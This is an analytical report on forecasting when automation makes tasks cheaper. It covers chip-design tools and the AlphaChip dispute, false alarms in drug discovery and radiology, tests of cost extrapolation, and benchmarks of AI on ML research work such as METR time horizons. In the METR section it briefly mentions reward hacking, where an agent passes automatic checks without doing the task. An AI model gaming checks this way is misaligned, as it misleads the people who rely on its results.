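Later editions gave even larger counterfactual estimates. *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* (Semiconductor Engineering) reports the estimate for 2011, and *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (Kahng, Lee and Li, 2016) reports the one for 2013.

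| Year of design | Estimated cost | Cost without newer methods | Methods left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | Those introduced since 1993 |
| 2011 | about $40 million | $7.7 billion | Those introduced from 1993 to 2009 |
| 2013 | $45.4 million | about $1 billion | Those introduced after 2000 |

The estimated saving fell between 2011 and 2013 because the later comparison assumes companies would still have the tools of the 1990s. The actual costs are not fully comparable either, since the 2013 figure includes software for the chip and the 2001 figure covers only hardware. ITRS put hardware design costs at $15.7 million in 2009, close to the 2001 estimate. The model projected that the cost of its 2013 example would reach $3.4 billion by 2028 if design methods stopped improving, but that assumes companies would keep making the chip more complex at any price.

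Kahng and colleagues also measured progress more directly, by running the same designs through versions of a leading layout program released between 2010 and 2015. In an older manufacturing process, the 2010 version's layouts used 13 percent more wire and 9 percent more power than the 2015 version's. In a newer process, two of the older versions left more than 5,000 manufacturing-rule violations in a test design and could not complete it. A benchmark of old tasks would have shown slow progress, even though the newer software could do work that the older software could not.

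### The dispute over Google's chip placement

In 2020 Google researchers introduced a machine learning method, later named AlphaChip, for placing macros, the large ready-made blocks on a chip, such as memories. Their 2021 paper in *Nature* reported that AlphaChip could produce, in under six hours, layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on all key measures. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared the method's layouts with human ones that had taken several weeks of repeated adjustments.

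AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. The network places macros one at a time on a grid, and a conventional program then positions the smaller cells in clusters. The software combines estimates of wire length and how crowded the chip is into a score called the proxy cost, and a lower score earns the network a higher reward. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for needing too many trials, and proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead.

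Other researchers at Google disputed the results in a 2022 study, claiming that well-implemented simulated annealing, the method Intel had used on the 386, did better. A group at the University of California, San Diego, also questioned Google's claims after testing its published code in 2023. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego group had not run the method as described in *Nature*. They said the group had skipped pre-training, in which the network first trains on other chips, and had stopped training too early. They also said it had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, half as many graphics processors, and outdated test chips.

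The San Diego researchers then repeated their tests to address these objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised late 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from the pre-trained network that Google released. They doubled the recommended amount of training, increased the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256, and added designs for a more modern manufacturing process. They also improved their version of simulated annealing.

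Across nine combinations of chip design and manufacturing process, simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven and a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip had fewer timing problems in more than half of the combinations. On the larger designs, human experts did better overall in five of six cases. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in one process show how far the methods differed.

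| Method | Total wiring | Total delay beyond the timing limits | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| Commercial program | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | 322 ns | under 12 hours of work |

At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and simulated annealing about $36. The difference matters little in a project that costs tens of millions of dollars, where a better layout would easily justify it. The commercial program is a bigger problem for Google's case. Cadence had offered it since 2019, so by the time of the *Nature* paper a new method had to beat existing software as well as people. For a buyer who already has a good program, the cost H in the break-even formula is the cost of using that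 program.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the proxy cost predicts the quality of a finished chip. In about 70 percent of pairs drawn from 30 good layouts of one design, the layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter final wiring, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The proxy cost had almost no relation to timing. A network trained to lower the proxy cost could therefore keep lowering it without improving the chip much.

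These tests do not fully settle the dispute. Cheng and colleagues used half as many collecting processes as the *Nature* paper, although they cite Google's own work to argue that this affects only speed. They left out a newer option in Google's code that combines AlphaChip with another placement method, because they were testing the original claims. Two of them had also helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to have beaten. But Google has not released all its data and code, and Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction as of November 2025.

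Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the method itself. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* states that every generation of Google's AI chips since 2020 has included AlphaChip layouts. The chipmaker MediaTek has also adopted it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Google says *Nature* investigated the original AlphaChip paper and found in its favour, but an outside expert who had praised the work in *Nature* retracted his commentary. Communications of the ACM reported that Google's 2024 update revived the criticism. Use in production shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that other methods would have done worse.

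Even if Google is right, placement is only one step in designing a chip. Kahng and colleagues describe a US defence research programme that hoped to cut the design time of certain complex chips from 130 weeks to 30. If placing macros by hand accounted for six of those 130 weeks, doing it instantly would shorten the project by less than 5 percent.

### AI agents for design and verification

Newer AI systems handle more of the design process. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents for chip design, covers research systems such as VerilogCoder, which writes Verilog code and traces errors through simulated signals, and Saarthi, which its developers call an AI formal verification engineer. In February 2026, Cadence and Siemens announced agents for design and verification. Anirudh Devgan, the head of Cadence, which sells chip design tools, had earlier predicted that AI would raise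 design productivity about a hundredfold, according to Semiconductor Engineering. That is over four times the gain in the ITRS model between 1990 and 2001.

Tests of these agents have also moved closer to engineers' work. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 2025 collection of Verilog problems that covers both design and verification, and two tests from 2026, one on repairing bugs from real hardware projects and one on verification from start to finish. The verification results matter most for forecasting costs, because an agent that writes RTL quickly gives engineers more code to check, and a repair that passes a test may still contain an error that the test does not cover. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites a talk titled "New verification unlocks AI-boosted chip design." If agents can make checking cheaper as well as writing, they could reduce the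 cost of a whole chip much more than Intel's synthesis software did, because verification was the larger part of the work that the software left to people.

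## Which early signals also precede false alarms

Intel's experience suggests that engineers automate a task sooner when they can easily check its results. Results were also easy to check in DNA sequencing and protein structure prediction. The table compares this signal with four others, listing when each appeared, how long it preceded the cost collapse, and whether people noticed it.

For sequencing, the collapse dates from January 2008, when new machines entered the official cost series. For protein structures, it dates from AlphaFold 2's results in November 2020. For chip design, it dates from 1989, when Intel released the 486, although only control logic, not whole chips, became much cheaper to design then.

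| Signal | DNA sequencing | Protein structures | Control logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component accuracy | Mixed: far more output in 2005, but worse raw accuracy in one design; 2.5 years; noticed | Contact precision, 2016; 4 years; specialists noticed | No score recorded |
| Small demonstration at full quality | Bacterial genomes, 2005; 2.5 years; noticed at once | Covid-19 virus proteins, 2020; months; almost nobody noticed | Layout of the 386's control logic, mid-1980s; about 4 years; noticed inside Intel |
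| Cheap checking | Repeated reads, and a reference genome from 2003; nearly 5 years; in routine use | Blind contest, 1994; 26 years; well known | Simulation of circuits against their description, by 1982; 7 years; in routine use |
| Standard inputs | The same four bases in all DNA; always present | Public databases; decades; well known | Cell library and formal language, mid-1980s; 3 to 4 years; noticed and resisted inside Intel |
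| New money or entrants | $38 million in grants, 2004; 3 years; trade press noticed | DeepMind's entry, 2018; 2 years; widely noticed | 15 job openings given up for tool-building, 1986; 3 years; known inside Intel |

Standard inputs and easy ways to check results mostly existed long before costs fell, so they are a poor guide to when costs will fall. New funding and small demonstrations usually came two to four years before the drop, and people close to the work noticed nearly all of them.

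These three cases are a biased sample because all of them ended in a cost collapse. We can use them to count how often a signal came before a collapse, but not how often the same signal appeared and costs stayed high. Drug discovery and radiology are two well-documented false alarms.

### Drug discovery

Many drugs work by acting on a particular protein. To find such a drug, chemists make compounds and test whether they affect the protein. From the 1980s, two techniques made these steps much cheaper. Combinatorial chemistry joins chemical building blocks in every combination, so a molecule with three positions and 20 choices for each gives 8,000 compounds. High-throughput screening uses robots to test large collections of compounds.

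*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes two estimates from a 2012 review by Scannell and colleagues. Combinatorial chemistry raised the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and high-throughput screening cut the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein tenfold from the mid-1990s.

Companies acted on these gains. *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* reports that many large firms closed their natural-product drug discovery programmes during the 1990s and early 2000s, partly because they expected combinatorial chemistry to supply better compounds for screening.

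Yet the cost of each approved drug, after inflation, roughly doubled every nine years between 1950 and 2010, which adds up to a 100-fold increase. Scannell and colleagues called this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

Antibiotics show how little the cheaper steps could yield. *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007) reports that GlaxoSmithKline evaluated more than 300 bacterial genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns over seven years. According to Vallance (2014), who ran the company's drug research, the campaigns produced five leads, or compounds promising enough to develop further. Pfizer got four from 62 campaigns. Vallance also notes that antibiotic candidates fail more often than those in other areas, so these figures are probably worse than the industry average.

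Scannell and Bosley's explanation centres on predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores on a laboratory test and their eventual results in patients. They model the two as jointly normal variables. In a simple version of the model, a company tests N compounds and develops the one with the highest score. The expected result of that compound in patients, in standard deviations above the average compound, is

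ρ × E(N),

where ρ is the predictive validity and E(N) is the expected top score among N compounds. E(N) is about 3.85 for 10,000 compounds and 4.86 for a million. If ρ is 0.5, testing 10,000 compounds gives an expected result of 1.93. If ρ is 0.4, testing a million gives 1.95. The company has to run a hundred times as many tests to make up for a fall of 0.1 in the correlation. Scannell and Bosley's fuller model gives similar results, with a change of 0.1 offsetting 10-fold or even 100-fold differences in the number of candidates tested.

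A company could easily overlook such a fall, because it judges each stage by the next one. If a compound passes the screen and then does well in animals, the screen looks successful, even if neither test predicts much about patients. Drug discovery therefore had cheap checks, but they measured the wrong thing. Only trials in people showed whether a drug worked, and those remained slow and expensive.

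Weak tests are one possible cause of the rising costs. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell also points to competition from old drugs whose patents have expired. These made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 percent. A new drug has to improve on them, which pushes companies towards diseases that are harder to treat. Costs also began rising decades before high-throughput screening, and they might have risen faster without the new tools. Still, the case shows that very large gains in the early steps did not reverse the trend.

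The trend broke around 2010. US drug approvals have roughly doubled since then, from 20 to 30 a year, but Scannell calls the improvement in productivity modest, and the average new drug now suits fewer patients. He attributes part of the improvement to genetics, which has given researchers more predictive models of some rare diseases. This supports his view that a lack of valid tests was the bottleneck.

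More recent figures show no collapse in drug development costs. The consultancy Deloitte put the average cost of developing a drug at $2.12 billion in 2023 and $2.23 billion in 2024, according to *Report shows increased pharma innovation despite rising R&D costs* (Moran, 2025). *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche et al., 2024) gives a much lower average of $879 million for 2000 to 2018, including failures and the cost of capital. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap between them does not indicate a trend.

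Forecast returns on drug research rose from 5.9 percent in 2024 to 7.0 percent in 2025, according to Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns*. But Deloitte attributes the increase to a few drugs for obesity and diabetes. Without them, the 2024 figure would have been 3.8 percent. Higher sales of a few products can raise returns even if discovery gets no cheaper.

### Radiology

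In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He expected deep learning to do the job better within five to ten years, as CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* recounts, and that period ended in 2026.

Radiology showed strong early signals of automation. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and took less than a second per scan. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

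Demand for radiologists nevertheless grew. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. Works in Progress puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, gives $571,000. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent across all occupations.

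Employment is a poor measure of whether a task has become cheaper, though. Cheaper scans, for example, can lead doctors to order more of them. Radiologists' productivity at a Vancouver hospital rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year after the hospital replaced film with digital images. As US hospitals made the same change, imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

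Adoption figures are better evidence that costs did not collapse. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who had started to pilot or deploy it reported a high degree of success.

Radiology lacked standard inputs because hospitals use different scanners and settings. A model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Among models whose number of test sites was reported in 2024, 38 percent had been tested on data from only one site. Developers also tended to train models on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, which are the cases doctors already handle best. Most models detected only one condition, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

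Checking was also expensive. Most cleared models are assistive, so a doctor still has to read the scan and sign the report. This makes the checking cost r in the break-even formula about as large as H, the cost of having a person do the task, and puts the break-even point close to 100 percent. Even a perfect model would save little under those rules. Regulators demand much stronger evidence before letting a model work alone, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed.

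IDx-DR, one of the few systems allowed to work without a doctor, shows what it takes to remove these obstacles. It looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, and only in adults without an earlier diagnosis of such damage. It needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. The company that sells it accepts liability for the system's errors when clinics follow the instructions.

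In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading scans. By the bottleneck formula, even instant reading would make them at most 1.56 times as productive. One reader of the Works in Progress article objected that this share is too low for a typical radiologist, because the study counted meals, teaching and surgical procedures. If the true share were 60 percent, the limit would be 2.5 times.

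Radiology had an earlier false alarm in which the technology was widely adopted. In the 1990s, software for finding breast cancer on X-rays improved doctors' accuracy in trials. US regulators approved it in 1998, the public insurer Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74 percent of screening X-rays.

The software performed badly in ordinary clinics. Researchers examined 430,000 X-rays from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted it. Those seven did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used the software found about half of the cancers, while a group without it found 68 percent. Apparently, doctors took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. The software had attracted money, approval and heavy use before anyone showed that it worked under normal conditions.

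### How often sudden progress happens

Drug discovery and radiology were also chosen for their outcomes, so they cannot show how common false alarms are. AI Impacts, a research group, studied a broader set of 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of Atlantic crossings. For each new record, its researchers extended the earlier trend, as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years ahead of that trend the record came.

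Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that clearly put a trend at least 100 years ahead, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. About 32 percent of the trends had at least one such jump, but the average rate was only about 0.1 percent per trend per year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports that 20 of the 38 trends had a jump of ten years or more when smaller jumps and jumps in unclear trends are included.

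Even this sample leans towards dramatic cases, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. Grace therefore treats the 32 percent as an upper bound at best. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a third of these, or 8 percent of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

A cost collapse can also fall far below AI Impacts' threshold. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 21-fold. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken about seven years, so the cost was six years ahead of its trend. An annual record of sequencing costs would therefore not have shown even a ten-year jump. Sharp changes in the rate of progress are a closer match to this kind of collapse, and 15 of the 38 trends had at least one. But some of the trends cover thousands of years,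 so that share is not the probability of such a change in the next ten years.

Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in features of individual products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in all other measures. Grace leaves open whether narrow measures jump more than broad ones. Jumps in narrow measures might average out in a broader one, but a narrow measure that improves smoothly can also overtake the broader record and make it rise sharply.

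Some of the jumps also had a visible cause. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached roughly 1,600 miles. By then they were several times as fast as ships, so the record speed for a crossing jumped in 1919. Someone who followed both speed and range could have predicted the jump. Grace suggested that intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern but had not checked how common it was.

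### Tests of cost extrapolation

If sudden changes are rare, extending the existing trend should usually work fairly well. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this on the costs of products ranging from transistors to beer. They began with 66 technologies, selected mainly because data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At each point in each record, they forecast the later costs by extending the average rate of change over the previous five years. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

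Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster uses m past yearly changes to look τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in units of the squared yearly volatility, which is the usual size of the shocks. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. With five past changes, the typical error grows from about 1.5 times the yearly volatility one year ahead to 7.7 times ten years ahead.

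Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a correction for these runs. The table applies the corrected formula to the full records of three technologies. The last two columns give the typical error, one standard deviation, as the factor by which the cost would end up above or below the forecast.

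| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Yearly volatility (log cost) | Typical error after 5 years | Typical error after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.1 times | 3.2 times |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 18 times | over 100 times |

The sequencing figures are rough because they rest on only 13 years of data, and the formula is less accurate for short records. In general, though, technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, so a forecaster should put wider error margins on a fast trend than on a slow one.

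The high volatility of sequencing costs also reflects their collapse, which a forecaster in 2007 had not yet seen. If costs in the six years before the break had been as steady as solar panel costs, the formula would have put the typical forecast error for January 2012 at less than a factor of two. The actual cost was about 1/150 of the trend value. Error margins estimated from a period of steady costs therefore give little protection against a change of method.

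Across all the technologies, however, Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. They had excluded 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting at the start of those records could not have known to exclude them, so the tests probably make falling costs look more dependable than they are.

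*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolating costs over time with Wright's law, which ties cost to the total number of units produced. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

### How far a signal should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a task a 10 percent chance of a cost collapse within ten years, then sees a signal that appears before 90 percent of collapses and in 40 percent of other cases. Among 1,000 such tasks, costs would collapse for 100, and the signal would appear for 90 of those. It would also appear for 360 of the other 900. Of the 450 tasks with the signal, costs would therefore collapse for only 90, or 20 percent.

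The same calculation is easier to extend in odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (rate in collapses / rate in other cases).

Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. A second signal of the same strength would raise the probability to 36 percent if it were independent of the first, but signals rarely are. A good demonstration, for example, tends to attract money. If the first signal appeared in only 10 percent of other cases instead of 40, it would raise the probability from 10 to 50 percent, so a forecaster gains most from finding signals that rarely precede false alarms.

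The absence of a common signal can be more informative than its presence. In the original example, the probability falls from 10 percent to less than 2 percent if the forecaster looks for the signal and does not find it.

The next table adds the two false alarms to the comparison.

| Signal | Three cost collapses | Drug discovery | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or cheaper components | Clear for protein structures, mixed for sequencing | Yes | Yes |
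| Small demonstration at full quality | Yes | No | Only on selected scans |
| Cheap check of the final result | Yes | No | No |
| Standard inputs | Yes | In the laboratory, but not in patients | No |
| New money or entrants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Better components and new funding appeared in both false alarms, so by themselves they should barely change a forecast. An easy way to check the final result is the best signal for telling real progress from false alarms. A small demonstration also helps if it meets the full standard under ordinary working conditions, which CheXNet's results did not.

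The evidence for this ranking is very weak. Using one-sided 95 percent limits, a signal that appears in three of three collapses could have a true rate among collapses as low as 37 percent. If it appears in neither of two false alarms, its true rate among false alarms could be as high as 78 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the signal might be more common in false alarms than in collapses. The limits also assume that the cases were drawn at random, which they were not.

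Hindsight also makes the ranking look stronger. We can now say that drug companies' laboratory tests were poor predictors of how patients would respond, but Scannell and Bosley point out that companies rarely measure that correlation directly. A forecaster in 1995 would have seen fast, cheap tests and might reasonably have recorded cheap checking as present.

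## Tests of AI on machine learning research tasks

In the cases so far, a quick check of the final result was the most useful way to tell real cost collapses from false alarms. Some parts of machine learning research have such checks. A program can tell whether code runs, or whether a new model answers more test questions than the last one, but finding out whether a research question was worth asking can take months.

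Most tests of AI cover the parts of research that are easy to check. The best systems now complete tasks of this kind that take a skilled person a day or more, but they do much worse on the rest of the work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that it had tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Which tests cover which parts of the work

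A researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to do next. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They note that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely leave out generating ideas and choosing between them.

The table compares four sets of tests. METR's time horizon suite consists mostly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In RE-Bench, AI agents try to improve a piece of machine learning code, and in PaperBench they try to replicate published papers. Epoch AI uses tasks that its employees do regularly.

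| Part of the work | Tests that cover it | Who or what judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Epoch's planning tasks | Researchers |
| Designing an experiment | Epoch's planning tasks | Researchers |
| Writing code | METR's suite, RE-Bench, PaperBench | Mostly software |
| Running the experiment | RE-Bench, PaperBench, Epoch's pilot experiment | Software, or researchers at Epoch |
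| Reading the results | Epoch's pilot experiment and data analysis | Researchers |
| Deciding what to do next | RE-Bench, but only in pursuit of a fixed goal | Software |

A choice between research ideas can sometimes be easy to check too. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But the systems were given the ideas, and benchmark results could show which was better.

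None of these tests measures how much faster research goes when people use AI. Field trials and company data provide more direct evidence, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI systems, and asks them to work as fast as they can. In the original 2025 study, METR paid extra for speed or success and set an eight-hour limit, according to a review on emptysqua.re.

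METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

Each AI system then attempts every task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers inspect suspicious ones for reward hacking, which means passing the automatic check without doing the task as intended.

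Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^k = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/k).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports from METR's results that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If the success rate follows a logistic curve in the log of task length, the 5.5-fold ratio between these horizons implies a slope, k, of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

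A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the success rate changes the date

When AI will automate eight-hour tasks depends on the success rate that counts as automation. The next table starts from GPT-5's curve, on the assumption that its steepness stays the same while horizons double every four months or every seven.

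| Success rate required | GPT-5's horizon | Date for eight-hour tasks, doubling every 4 months | Date for eight-hour tasks, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.8 hours | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | January 2027 | early 2028 |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | late 2028 | mid-2031 |

The same model and trend therefore give dates more than three years apart, even at the faster pace. The right row depends on the success rate at which the machine pays for itself. With the costs in the earlier worked example, that rate is 25 percent, so GPT-5 would already have been worth trying on eight-hour tasks. If nobody will check the output, a success rate of 99 percent may be too low.

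The 25% and 99% rows are rough estimates, extrapolated from a curve drawn through two points. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

### Current horizons and the shortage of long tasks

The original study found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. These rates correspond to doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gave the doubling time as four months.

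According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The previous record, set by a model released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval was so wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 19 were estimated to take a human more than eight hours, and METR had often guessed the human times for long tasks instead of measuring them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time and four reliably. When a system can do most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate drops below half.

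METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its newly enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A forecaster who trusted scores near this limit could mistake a shortage of hard tasks for a slowdown in AI progress.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's employees considered useful. In another, models were worse than people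 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI had raised a similar concern about its own finding that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### What the human times leave uncertain

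Errors in the human task times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with several treatments of those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every case. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

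This uncertainty has a fairly small effect on predicted dates. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves a predicted date by about five months, less than the ten months between the 50 and 80 percent rows. But the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

METR also points out that its contractors start without any knowledge of the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to what a new hire could do in eight hours, and an experienced employee might do the same work much faster. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

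Nguyen and Fithian found that the time humans take to complete a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder for AI systems, so horizons would have grown unusually fast as models passed through that range, even if their underlying ability was improving at a constant rate.

Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon still works for very long tasks. People can usually divide a month-long project into parts, though they can rarely divide a one-hour debugging task, because each of its steps depends on the one before. If all long projects can be divided, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents dividing the work and others doing the parts.

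Cotra thinks agents probably won't be able to fully divide a long project into parts that can be done separately. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Whether agents can do this matters a lot for forecasts. A six-month project is about 1,000 hours of work, and if time horizons double every four months, they would take about 15 months to grow from 80 hours to 1,000. If agents can divide the work themselves, they could do the project without waiting for that growth.

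### Research engineering and replication

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven research engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster without changing what it does. To set a human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had a total of two hours per task. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts. An eight-hour run cost about $123 for an agent and $1,855 for an expert.

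PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, asks agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped break the work into 8,316 items that a judge can grade separately. The best agent scored 21 percent. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41 percent after 48 hours, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's o1 model. The model was ahead in the early hours, but people overtook it later.

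These scores are now out of date. METR's time horizon suite includes tasks from RE-Bench, and by February 2026 the best model's estimated horizon was longer than RE-Bench's eight hours. In 2024, a forecaster who looked only at the 32-hour comparison would have concluded that agents were far behind. Agents had already overtaken experts in the two-hour comparison, which was the early signal.

PaperBench also shows how checking can become cheaper. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one replication, whereas an AI judge did it for about $66, with some errors. An agent's attempt cost about $400. Automated grading is possible because the replicated paper's authors have already listed what a correct replication contains, and no such list exists for a new research project.

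Newer tests cover more fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in 11 fields, including AI self-improvement, alignment and chip design. They rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering, so it may be a poor choice for the coding in a research project.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on its employees' regular work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

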